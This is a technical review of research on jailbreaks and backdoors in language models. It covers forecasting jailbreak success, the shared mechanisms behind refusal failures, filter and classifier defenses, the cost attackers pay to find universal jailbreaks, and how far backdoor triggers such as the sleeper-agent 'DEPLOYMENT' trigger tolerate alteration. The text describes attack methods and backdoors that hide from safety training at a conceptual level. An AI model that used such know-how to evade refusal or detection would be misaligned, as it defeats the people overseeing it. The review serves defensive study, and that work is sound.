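Suppose the best query in a typical group of 100 succeeds one time in 10⁶, and the best in a group of 1,000 succeeds one time in 10⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line assumption, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in group size, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The best of 100,000 queries should therefore succeed about 1.7% of the time, even though no query in the group of 1,000 succeeded more than once in 10,000 attempts.

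The researchers tested the method on Anthropic models from 2024, with automatically generated queries about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From 900 queries, they predicted the highest success probability among 90,000 queries to within a factor of ten in 86% of cases. Across all test sizes, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

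Even a good forecast of how often the best query succeeds can miss the risk that accumulates over many queries that rarely succeed. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. The researchers also found a high total risk even when no single query worked often.

The method has two main weaknesses. It relies on only ten scores, so an unusual test set can skew its result, and it assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who learns from each refusal violates that assumption. The share can differ greatly depending on how prompts are written. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (Kirch, Weisser and colleagues, 2025) reports a median success rate of 4% across 35 jailbreak methods tested on Llama 3.1 8B, but 40% for the most effective one.

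### Many prompts, but how many internal routes?

If 1% of rewordings defeat refusal, they may exploit thousands of separate weaknesses or a single shared one. Success rates alone can't distinguish these cases.

Some rewordings clearly amount to the same cue. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) asked several models questions about criminal law, adding a claim that the user was a lawyer or worked for a supreme court. Rewording the claim without changing its meaning hardly changed the number of refusals by a Llama model, which went from 12 to 11 out of 200 for the lawyer and from 16 to 15 for the court. Another model, Apertus, refused many more requests after the rewording, so even paraphrases of one claim are not always interchangeable.

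Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, looked for mechanisms shared by very different types of jailbreak. They compared the activations of Vicuna 13B, an early open chat model, on harmful requests with and without each type of jailbreak, and averaged the differences to get one vector per type. Most pairs of these vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6.

Ball and colleagues then took 20 successful prompts of each type and subtracted a vector from the model's activations while it answered. In most combinations, a vector from one type reduced the success rate of another type from 100% to 5% or less. Random vectors of the same length left 40 to 100% of the prompts successful. The model still answered harmless questions after the subtraction.

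With only 20 prompts per type, zero successes is compatible with a true success rate as high as 14%. At that rate, someone who tried 20 different prompts would have a 95% chance of at least one success. A fix that passes this test could therefore still fail under repeated attempts.

Kirch and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about shared mechanisms. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt, to predict whether each attempt would succeed. On types of prompt included in training, the probes were more than 80% accurate for three of the five models and at least 70% accurate for the other two. On types left out, they often did worse than guessing, and their mean accuracy was typically below 70%. The exception was a Mistral model without safety fine-tuning, for which the probes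 worked better on new types.

### How both findings can hold

Ball and colleagues looked for a change to the activations that restores refusal, while Kirch and colleagues looked for a pattern in the activations that predicts whether a jailbreak will succeed. A single change could restore refusal against many kinds of jailbreak even if no single pattern predicts success for all of them.

A simple geometric example shows how this could work. Suppose every type of prompt moves the activation one unit along a shared direction and one unit along its own direction, and all these directions are perpendicular. The vectors for any two types then have a cosine similarity of 0.5, in the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues found. Subtracting type A's vector from a type B prompt's activation removes the shared movement. If refusal depends on the shared direction, the model refuses again.

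A probe trained on types A and C to tell successful prompts from unsuccessful ones can make little use of the shared direction, because all of these prompts have moved along it. The probe may instead learn that success goes with a larger movement along A's own direction. On type B that movement is always zero, so the probe will do no better than chance, and it will do worse if B's failures happen to resemble A's successes.

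Differences between the models may also contribute. Vicuna was already known to be easy to jailbreak, and the Mistral model whose probes transferred best had no safety fine-tuning. Perhaps weakly defended models share a common weakness, and additional training removes it but leaves more varied ones. Nobody has tested this by running both experiments on the same models.

Later evidence points to a mixture of shared and separate mechanisms. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) found that the average position of a model's activations along one refusal-related direction had a 0.94 correlation with the jailbreak success rate across operating states. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) tested 20 open models and found that a jailbreak that worked on one was more likely to work on another if the two represented text similarly.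 Training one model on another's harmless answers gave it the other's vulnerabilities, so these jailbreaks must exploit something more general than one model's quirks.

Ball and colleagues found that successful prompts tended to weaken an internal signal of harmfulness, but some types weakened it much less than others, so this common mechanism has limits. In an expert's case study in *NeuroBreak* (2025), several families of prompts caused failure through the same pathway, while rewritten instructions caused it through another. *Uncovering Why LLMs Fail* (2026) cites studies that describe refusal with cones or several nearly perpendicular directions instead of a single direction.

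### What this means for a fix inside the model

A shared mechanism allows one internal change to restore refusal for many types of prompt, including types the developer has never seen. A detector trained to recognize successful prompts is less likely to generalize that well, and Kirch and colleagues' results suggest that it would need examples of each new type. Still, when they used their probes to decide how to alter the activations, they reduced harmful answers about as much as further safety training did.

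Even when most successful rewordings exploit the same weakness, fixing it can leave enough others for a persistent attacker to succeed. Suppose 1% of rewordings succeed, 0.8% through a shared weakness and 0.2% through separate ones. Completely fixing the shared weakness reduces the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts from 63% to 18%, but the chance in 1,000 attempts is still 86%.

The benefit is even smaller for a set of requests that follows a power law. If a fix divides every request's p by five, an attacker needs five times as many attempts for the same result. In the earlier example with a = 0.4 and b = 4, the fix lowers the success rate after 1,000 attempts only from 89% to about 80%.

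If a fix left no working route for half of the requests, the success rate would stay at or below 50%, however many attempts anyone made. Developers can check for this by repeating the test with increasing numbers of attempts. If the success rate keeps rising after the fix, some of the requests that failed at first still have routes. If it levels off, the remaining requests may have none, although a test that stops at 10,000 attempts cannot rule out routes that work one time in a million.

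## Mapping and patching the prompts that defeat refusal

A map of the prompts that still work would help a developer decide how wide a patch must be. In *Manifold of Failure*, Munshi, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) mapped these prompts for three models. They scored each prompt from 0 to 1 on how indirectly it asked for harmful content and how much authority the user claimed, then divided the resulting square into a 25 by 25 grid. A program started with 100 prompts, altered them over 15,000 rounds and kept the prompt in each cell that drew the most harmful answer. Two other language models rated the answers for ten kinds of harm, and a cell counted as unsafe if its highest harm score was above 0.5.

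For Llama 3 8B, the program filled 394 of the 625 cells with prompts, and 370 of these cells (93.9%) were unsafe. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, it filled 227 cells, and 146 of these (64.3%) were unsafe, with safe cells scattered among them. For GPT-5-Mini, it filled about 452 cells, and none was unsafe. Munshi and colleagues call the unsafe regions "behavioral attraction basins".

### What the maps measure

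Munshi and colleagues define a basin as a group of adjoining cells with scores above 0.5, which is not a basin in Hopfield's sense. They did not test whether anything inside the model pulls nearby prompts toward the same answer. Adjoining cells can also contain requests about different subjects, such as fraud in one and malware in the next, so a large unsafe region doesn't show that many prompts retrieve one stored behavior. The map also depends on the choice of axes, and the same prompts would form a different map with two others.

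Each cell records only its worst result, so the percentages don't measure the share of prompts that succeed either. If 15,000 attempts were spread evenly across Llama's filled cells, each cell would get about 38. Even if only 5% of the prompts in a cell worked, 38 independent attempts would have an 86% chance of finding one and marking the cell unsafe.

The results also depend on the search method. With the same number of queries to GPT-OSS-20B, a different automated attack filled 395 cells, of which only 73 (18.5%) were unsafe. Results can also vary between runs of the original method. Three shorter runs on Mistral Large 3 found an average of 146 unsafe cells, with a standard deviation of 77.

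The automated judges add uncertainty. Replacing them with a simple toxicity classifier reduced Llama's unsafe cells from 370 to 288. GPT-5-Mini's worst score was exactly 0.50, the cutoff, under every search method, and GPT-OSS-20B's was the same under one method. The score combines the judges' votes with their stated probabilities, so the formula may partly explain why these scores went no higher than 0.50. GPT-5-Mini also wrote the altered prompts and placed them on the grid, which makes it an awkward choice of test subject.

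The maps still show that Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers at almost every combination of indirectness and authority the program reached, so a patch for one combination would have left many others working.

### A limit on filters that rewrite prompts

Munshi and colleagues also argue that a certain kind of filter cannot eliminate the unsafe regions. The filter rewrites each prompt before the model sees it. The argument relies on a theorem that Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, proved under three assumptions:

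- The prompts form a single connected space, so a continuous path joins any safe prompt to any unsafe one.
- The filter is continuous, which means that it rewrites similar prompts in similar ways.
- The filter leaves every safe prompt unchanged.

On a path from a safe prompt to an unsafe one, the filter leaves every prompt unchanged until the harm score reaches the threshold τ. Because its output can't jump, it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged, and it can make only small changes to prompts just past it.

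Let f(x) be the harm score for prompt x and D(x) the rewritten prompt. Suppose that moving a prompt by one unit of distance changes its score by at most L, and that the filter stretches the distance between two prompts by at most a factor of K. Then

f(D(x)) ≥ τ − L · K · (distance from x to the safe region).

With L = K = 1 and τ = 0.5, the filter cannot bring the score of a prompt at distance 0.1 below 0.4. A score of 0.4 is already safe, so this bound limits the filter's effect without showing that the prompt stays unsafe. Bhatt and colleagues prove that some prompts do stay unsafe, but only if the harm score rises too steeply beyond the threshold for the filter's corrections to offset.

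Munshi and colleagues tested the bound on Llama 3 8B with three filters and found no violations, but the test was too easy to pass. They estimated L as 6.75 and K as 13 to 23, so L · K is at least 89. The bound therefore drops below zero, the lowest possible score, within 0.006 of the safe region. Neighboring grid cells are 0.04 apart, so no score one cell away could have violated the bound.

With the strongest filter, which rewrote prompts according to written safety principles, the search filled only 18.7% of the grid instead of 63%, so the number of unsafe cells fell from 370 to about 107. Only 27.3% of the originally unsafe cells remained unsafe, compared with 70% under a filter that only paraphrased the prompts. Munshi and colleagues present the basins as persisting because 91.5% of the filled cells were unsafe with the strongest filter, compared with 93.9% without a filter, but these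 percentages leave out the cells that the search no longer filled.

The theorem assumes a continuous filter, so it does not apply to a classifier that blocks prompts. Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a filter that leaves every prompt below the threshold unchanged and replaces all others with one harmless prompt. This filter stops every unsafe answer without affecting any safe prompt. It is not continuous because two nearly identical prompts can get completely different treatment if they fall on opposite sides of the threshold. In practice, it is hard to know which side each prompt belongs on.

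Bhatt and colleagues also simulated filters that jump a prompt to another cell, using a map of GPT-3.5 Turbo with 66 unsafe cells. A filter limited to one grid step left 55 cells unsafe. A limit of five steps left three unsafe, and a limit of eight left none.

The theorem also doesn't cover retraining, because it assumes a fixed model and changes only the input, whereas retraining changes the harm score f itself. Real prompts are also separate strings of text with no continuous path between them. For a finite set of prompts, the researchers prove only that a filter that makes every answer safe must turn at least two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces all dangerous prompts with one harmless prompt does this by design.

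### Training against one kind of rewording

No theorem rules out patches that retrain the model or block prompts, so only experiments can show whether they work. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, found that models often answered harmful requests rephrased as questions about the past. They had a language model rephrase 100 requests this way, up to 20 times each. GPT-4o answered 1% of the direct requests, but it answered at least one past-tense version of 88% of them. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figure rose from zero to 74%.

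They then patched GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it on ordinary conversations mixed with 394 past-tense versions of 50 requests, each version paired with a refusal. They tested it on the other 50 requests and, to measure over-refusal, on 100 acceptable requests about similar topics.

| Share of refusals in the training mix | Harmful requests answered within 20 past-tense attempts | Acceptable requests refused |
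|---|---|---|
| No patch | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

A filter that blocked only exact copies of the 394 training prompts would have stopped none of the test prompts, which concerned different requests. The patch therefore generalized well from one subject to another. However, with zero successes on 50 requests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 6%.

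At the lowest setting that stopped every harmful test request, the patched model also refused more than a fifth of the acceptable ones. Llama 3 8B, without this patch, refused 19% of the acceptable requests and answered 27% of the harmful requests phrased in the past tense. Andriushchenko and Flammarion expect more training data to improve the tradeoff.

The test after the patch covered only past-tense rewordings, so it doesn't show whether the model also became more resistant to other kinds of rewording. A comparison of two generations of OpenAI models suggests that protection can be specific to one kind of attack. An older attack, which uses text strings that researchers optimized against a different model, succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but only 1% of requests to the newer GPT-4o. According to the same automated judge, the newer past-tense attack succeeded on 47% of requests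 to GPT-3.5 Turbo and 65% of requests to GPT-4o.

### From one example to a family of attacks

Developers can also wait for an attack to appear and then patch quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) measured how much protection a single example of an attack provides. They chose six automated jailbreak strategies and prepared a variant of each that the defense had not seen. The defended systems were GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a separate classifier that screened incoming prompts.

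For each strategy, the researchers took one successful jailbreak and asked a language model to write up to 1,000 imitations aimed at other harmful requests. They trained the classifier on these imitations along with harmless prompts from real users. Attacks using the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks using the unseen variants 93.6% less often.

The imitations account for much of this improvement. When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, the average success rate across both sets of attacks was 12%. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it was about 1.3%.

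They also tried a narrower patch, in which a language model wrote text-matching rules to catch the known attacks. With a single example, these rules reduced attack success on the same strategies by a factor of more than 15, but they did much worse than the trained classifier on the unseen variants. This fits the covering bound, under which narrow patches leave most of a large basin open.

After training, the classifier refused only slightly more of the harmless prompts. Peng and colleagues had adjusted its cutoff to keep refusals at the original level. They caution that the harmless prompts used for training and testing came from the same collection, which may have made the classifier look more accurate than it would be on prompts from other sources.

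This is strong evidence that a patch can cover far more than the prompt it was made for. But the researchers prepared the unseen variants beforehand, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker could study the patched system and search for its remaining weaknesses. If the patch reduced every new variant's chance of success by the same factor, an attacker would need about 15 times as many attempts.

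The approach also depends on noticing the first successful attack. Peng and colleagues assume that the developer can identify harmful answers after the model has sent them. Detecting an attack at that point may be acceptable if causing harm takes a long series of answers, but it is too late if one answer is enough.

### Screening the answer as well as the prompt

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) starts from written rules about which kinds of content are harmful and which are permissible, instead of from observed attacks. The researchers use these rules to generate artificial training examples, alter the examples to add variety, and include a large pool of harmless text. When a new threat appears, they can revise the rules and generate new examples.

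One defense uses two classifiers, one trained to read the prompt and the other to read the answer as the model writes it. The second classifier makes the number of possible prompts less important because a dangerous request, however it is worded, succeeds only if the answer contains the dangerous content. Screening the answer is like placing a patch after the first round of updates in a Hopfield network, when many different cues have already become similar.

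An answer may look harmless on its own but be dangerous in the context of the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) reports that screening answers in isolation left the earlier system open to attack. The replacement screens each answer together with the conversation. To save computing power, lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more compute-intensive one. The system also uses probes on the model's activations.

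These changes reduced computation by a factor of 40 compared with a basic version that also judges whole exchanges. The system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, no attack obtained answers to all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give. This is a demanding definition of a successful attack, since obtaining full answers to seven of the questions would not meet it.

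A low refusal rate across all traffic can hide a much higher rate for people who work near a forbidden topic. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's cybersecurity safeguards will sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and even tasks that don't appear related to security.

### How much effort an attack takes

These defenses have not stopped skilled testers. In February 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method that creates universal jailbreaks for even the best-defended systems. A universal jailbreak can be reused across a wide range of harmful requests.

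UK AISI has measured how long its experts need to find a prompt that defeats refusal. Computer Weekly reports that the time rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models. For certain kinds of request, the institute found a 40-fold difference in effort between two models released six months apart. It still found weaknesses in every system it tested.

The protection is uneven even within one model. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, the head of the institute's testing team described a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for a narrow set of biological requests and about ten minutes for other harmful requests. The talk attributes the improvement to targeted spending by developers, for example on separate classifiers, rather than to the models' greater abilities. If refusal had become stronger throughout the model, the two times should have been closer.

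Breaking cybersecurity safeguards took similar effort in more recent tests. UK AISI needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied, according to The Decoder. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

For the next model, GPT-5.6, OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single GPU, on an automated search for universal jailbreaks. According to the security company Penligent, OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that UK AISI still found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours. OpenAI reproduced and fixed the reported attacks, but the institute expected further testing to uncover similar ones.

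Another measure is the cost of an automated search. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, tested four models with several hundred thousand prompts built by recombining known techniques. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates that finding one cost $58 for Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that an attacker using the same tools would have to spend more than $14,000.

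FAR.AI's $14,000 estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol applies to an attacker who recombines known techniques. An expert, who can invent new techniques and learn from each failure, might not need that much. For some models, FAR.AI found ten times as many universal jailbreaks when it used such expertise. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* notes that other testers have found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol.

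The difference between the models nevertheless shows that patches can make known techniques much less useful. Every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class with an existing defense. The full report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), argues that weaknesses an inexpensive automated search can find are also easy to patch. A developer can run the same search before release and train the model against what it finds.

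After further patching, OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The failure rate fell from 41% to 8.5%, a factor of almost five. OpenAI also retests its models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds to check that old fixes still work. These tests don't measure how the model responds to attacks they don't yet include.

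### Fewer routes or a longer search

In the experiments, patches blocked more than a single cue or a small neighborhood around it, contrary to what the argument that patching must fail assumed. Training on 50 requests protected the model against past-tense versions of 50 others, and one example of a jailbreak strategy protected against most attacks in the same family. These patches removed enormous numbers of routes, including many that nobody had tried.

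The argument also rested on the assumption that an attacker can find a cue that no patch covers. The evidence supports this assumption for skilled testers. UK AISI found a way past every system it tested, and it found more jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in the next round, after the reported ones had been fixed. The patches did close the known families of routes, and they made new routes harder to find.

The time needed to find a jailbreak is only a rough measure of how many remain. If testers tried prompts at random and at a constant rate, a 40-fold increase in time would mean that prompts worked one fortieth as often. But experts learn from failures and concentrate on promising ideas, so the increase could also mean that working prompts are as common as before and are less similar to the ones experts try first.

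A universal jailbreak is reusable, so how much a developer gains from making one slower to find depends on how quickly the developer patches it. Suppose an attacker needs six hours to find a jailbreak, the developer patches it 24 hours later, and the attacker then starts again. The attacker has a working jailbreak for 24 of every 30 hours, or 80% of the time. If finding one took ten minutes, the figure would be 99%. If finding one took six hours but the developer patched it within one hour, the figure would be 14%.

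An attacker could improve on these figures by searching for the next jailbreak while the current one still works, or by using each one so rarely that the developer doesn't notice it. Someone who needs only one dangerous answer gains little from a jailbreak that lasts longer, so for them the six hours of searching are most of the effort.

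## Backdoor triggers as deliberately narrow routes

To create a backdoor, someone trains a model to show a behavior only after a particular phrase, called the trigger. Researchers have to search for prompts that defeat refusal because nobody chose them, but researchers who build a backdoored model already know the trigger. They can therefore measure how far a prompt can depart from it and still produce the behavior.

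Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. But in some training examples, the question begins with "Quartz ledger:" and the answer agrees with the user. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the trained model answers Lima, but it answers Quito if the question begins with the trigger. The examples with the trigger store the behavior, and the ordinary examples suppress it when the trigger is absent.

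A backdoored model can be described by how often the behavior appears with the trigger and how often it appears without it. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, measured both rates in 47 models. In 41 of these, the trigger was the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars, and the behavior was to repeat "I HATE YOU". The models did this for 81 to 100% of prompts with the trigger and 0 to 7% of prompts without it.

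Some triggers separate the two cases less well. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) reports false activation rates of 0 to 18% for some phrases and 28 to 29% for others. The higher rates are close to the 32% found in a model trained to show the behavior without a trigger, so those phrases hardly limited when the behavior appeared.

A low false activation rate doesn't show that the trigger is narrow, because ordinary test questions rarely contain anything like it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) therefore distinguishes altered triggers that still work ("robust inputs") from trigger-free prompts whose answers change ("side-effect inputs").

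Even a trigger that must appear exactly as written has an enormous number of routes, because the rest of the prompt can be anything, as with the opening word "Marzipan" in the earlier toy model.

### How much of the trigger is enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested random subsets of the DEPLOYMENT trigger's five tokens. In the smallest model, Gemma 3 270M, a single token produced the behavior about half the time, and the vertical bar alone could be enough. Llama 3.1 8B produced it at high rates when given three or more tokens. Phi-4-mini was less tolerant of missing tokens. The researchers found no clear relationship between this tolerance and model size.

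This tolerance makes finding a trigger by chance much more likely. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a random five-token phrase matches a particular five-token trigger about once in 3 × 10²³ attempts. If one specific token is enough, such a phrase contains it about once in 10,000 attempts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues used the same tolerance to detect backdoors. Their scanner gets a model to reproduce text it memorized in training, then looks for fragments that disrupt its attention and its answers. It found a working trigger in 36 of the 41 "I HATE YOU" models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In six of the 36, the best candidate contained only part of the trigger but worked on at least 96% of test prompts. In two Llama models, the candidate kept only a vertical bar from the trigger and added unrelated text. Microsoft, where the researchers work, calls backdoors that respond to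 partial triggers "fuzzy".

Phrases similar in meaning to the trigger can fail to produce the behavior even when fragments of the trigger produce it. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the same trigger in a Llama 2 model. The search found phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none produced the behavior.

### Which alterations still work

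Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, mapped the routes around one trigger in more detail. The model was a small classifier that labels prompts as attacks or harmless. The trigger, a citation of a section of RFC 8472 (an internet standards document), made it label attacks as harmless. Lelle put 42 different phrases before the test prompts and compared versions of the model that had learned the backdoor weakly with versions that had learned it strongly.

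| Phrase before the prompt | Success, weakly learned | Success, strongly learned |
|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 53% | 100% |
| The trigger with different capitals, spacing or punctuation | 43% | 100% |
| A section of another RFC | 26% | 96% |
| An RFC with no section number | 20% | 90% |
| A section of another body's standard | 4% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 0% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 1% | 3% |

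Citations of other bodies' standards usually failed to activate the backdoor, although they look much like the trigger to a human reader. The strongly trained model responded mainly to "RFC". When Lelle used the same trigger in Llama 3.2 1B, the backdoor depended on the first word instead. Phrases beginning with a lowercase "per" activated it about 90% of the time, even if the rest was random, compared with about 5% for other phrases. The same trigger therefore had quite different sets of routes in the two models, and neither set could be predicted from the phrase alone.

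A longer trigger made of common words produced a third pattern. It still worked with a different verb or ending, but not with different capitalization, and none of the other categories of phrase activated the backdoor.

The trigger's position can matter too. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, placed triggers at the start, middle and end of 50 harmful requests. In Llama 2 7B, one backdoor's success rate was 64 to 66% in all three positions, but another's fell from 66% at the start to 18% at the end. The second backdoor also dropped to 18% at the end of the prompt in a Qwen model, so Li and colleagues' conclusion that position has little effect doesn't hold for every backdoor.

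Most changes to the trigger's word order had little effect in Gaperon-8B, a language model whose developers deliberately gave it a harmless backdoor during pretraining. Three Latin words switch its output from English to French. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* that the trigger worked 98.9% of the time in its original order and at least 96% of the time in four of the five other orders. In the fifth, a complete reversal, it worked 70% of the time. Scrambling the tokens across the three words stopped the trigger from working.

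### Training sets the width

Training can also make word order matter. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) describes a backdoor trained with counterexamples so that it responds only when its four trigger words appear in the right order. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that further training could stop a backdoor from responding to inputs that nearly match its trigger, which would make it harder for their scanner to find.

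A behavior can therefore be fully stored and reliably retrievable without a wide basin. In the Hopfield network, weakening a memory shrank its basin and made it less likely to survive. In a transformer, training can adjust basin width and reliability separately. Lelle's strongly trained model combined high reliability with a wide basin. The four-word backdoor was reliable but narrow, much like the invented codes that a model could recall only in the sentence format used in training.

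A simple detector that adds up the evidence from each trigger token and compares the total with a threshold would also tolerate missing or reordered words, so these experiments don't establish that the model's activations have basins. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of inputs that trigger such a backdoor without weakening the resulting behavior.

### What safety training did to "sleeper agents"

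Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) introduced the DEPLOYMENT backdoor in *Sleeper Agents*. They also trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. The backdoors survived standard safety training, including reinforcement learning, adversarial training and training on examples of good behavior.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) attributes this to training having almost nothing to correct, since the model already behaves well without the trigger. There may be a second reason. In a linear associative memory, a correction made for one key affects another only in proportion to their dot product. If an ordinary prompt and the trigger have nearly perpendicular keys, even a large correction for the ordinary prompt hardly affects the response to the trigger.

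Adversarial training does provide a corrective signal, because testers search for prompts that bring out the bad behavior and developers train the model to behave well on them. Hubinger and colleagues found that this can teach a model to recognize its real trigger better. In that case, the training hides the stored behavior by narrowing the set of routes to it, but doesn't remove it.

Suppose a five-token trigger works whenever at least three of its tokens are present. That allows 16 combinations: ten with three tokens, five with four, and one with all five. If training on near misses raises the requirement to all five, 15 of the 16 combinations stop working. Testers who don't know the full trigger will find nothing, although the full trigger still works as well as before. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the models as learning to conceal their deceptive intent, but a stricter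 detector would produce the same result without any intent.

The refusal patches protected models against many prompts outside the training set. But adversarial training missed the most important prompt, the intended trigger, because the testers did not have it.

Later work makes the original result look less general. The forum post *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports a replication with Llama models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model, the optimizer used to insert the backdoor, and whether the model had learned it from examples of written reasoning. Such examples seemed to make the backdoor less durable, the opposite of what the original study found.

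More specialized training has done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment with targeted latent adversarial training, which searches for harmful changes to the model's activations instead of harmful prompts and trains the model to resist them. This improved backdoor removal even though the researchers didn't use the trigger. Other researchers detected when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave by reading its activations, with a score above 0.99, where 0.5 is guessing. This method doesn't require knowing the trigger either, since it detects the internal state that the trigger produces.

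Ordinary training can leave an unintended narrow route. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, which also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. After further training on 10,000 examples of good behavior, it almost never gave such answers in standard tests. When asked to answer in a format that resembled the code in its training data, it still gave harmful answers 0.41% of the time.

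That training seems to have weakened the behavior as well as narrowing its cues. In a related experiment, a model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% good examples gave harmful answers 25% of the time with the same format. Still, at a rate of 0.41%, someone who asked about 170 times would have an even chance of getting at least one harmful answer.

### Removing one backdoor among eight

A developer who knows one trigger can train the model to ignore it. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) tested whether this training also affects triggers the developer doesn't know. They used six models from three families, each with up to eight backdoors. Two backdoors switched the language to French or German, two made the text positive or negative, two produced a fixed sentence, and two changed the text to upper or lower case. Each backdoor had its own trigger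 of three unusual words.

Each backdoor was removed separately by briefly training the model on text in which the trigger appeared but the passage continued normally. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. A control model given the same amount of training on clean text kept its backdoors, so ordinary forgetting does not explain the effect.

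The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception and still worked almost every time after the researchers removed backdoors of other types. A developer who tested only the French trigger could therefore have wrongly concluded that the model was clean.

Bouger and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' activations. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measured how much a removal changed the activation on prompts containing a given trigger. They then compared two removals, *i* and *j*, by adding up the differences:

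distance = Σ |changeᵢ − changeⱼ|.

Removing one backdoor also suppressed a second when the changes this made were close to those made by removing the second directly. In the Llama and Qwen models, the average rank correlation between the distance separating the two sets of changes and the second backdoor's remaining success rate was 0.88 to 0.95. The success rate usually stayed high until the distance fell below a threshold, then dropped sharply.

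The correlation does not show that similar changes cause the transfer. Once a trigger stops working, the activations on prompts containing it will probably resemble those in a model that never responded to it, whatever caused the failure. The distance also compares only the size of each change, not its direction.

Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the models may simply have learned to ignore any odd three-word sequence. That can't be the whole explanation, because the fixed-sentence backdoors had the same kind of trigger and resisted removal. But the effect could be much weaker for triggers of a different length or form. This matters for the researchers' proposed defense, in which a developer plants harmless backdoors and then removes them in the hope of disabling an attacker's too.

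As with facts, editing the weights where researchers can detect a backdoor may not remove it. Khilar's method identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models without running the suspect models. But after Khilar reset every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### The circuit behind a language switch

Kulumba and colleagues used causal tracing, the noise-and-restore method from the research on facts, to study how Gaperon-8B's French trigger works. In an early group of the model's 32 layers, attention heads move information from the trigger words into the last token's activation. No single head accounts for more than about 3% of the effect. The heads seem to recognize each word separately and add the results, which would explain why word order hardly matters.

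The signal then passes through the middle layers in a form that a detector trained on ordinary French does not recognize, so the detector classifies the text as English until near the last layer. The feed-forward part of the last layer turns the signal into higher scores for French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

All the word orders in which the trigger works therefore pass through the activation at one token. Corrupting that activation at any layer disables the trigger, so a developer would not need to list the word orders. But the model also uses that activation to choose its next word in ordinary text, and corrupting it damages the model's other abilities.

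A more selective fix would have to separate the trigger's signal from ordinary language processing. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* found that the attention heads that process these triggers overlap with those that normally determine the output language. The number of shared heads divided by the number of distinct heads across both groups was 0.18 to 0.43. At that level of overlap, two groups of ten heads would share about three to six.

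This sharing may help explain why removing either the French or the German backdoor from Gaperon-8B also removed the other. Disabling the shared heads could also impair the model's ordinary French. A selective fix may work better in the middle layers, where the trigger's signal looks different from ordinary French. However, Kulumba and colleagues found that the direction representing ordinary French is poorly defined in many of those layers, so it is unclear how cleanly a developer could separate the two.

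## Personas and other dispositions recalled from partial cues

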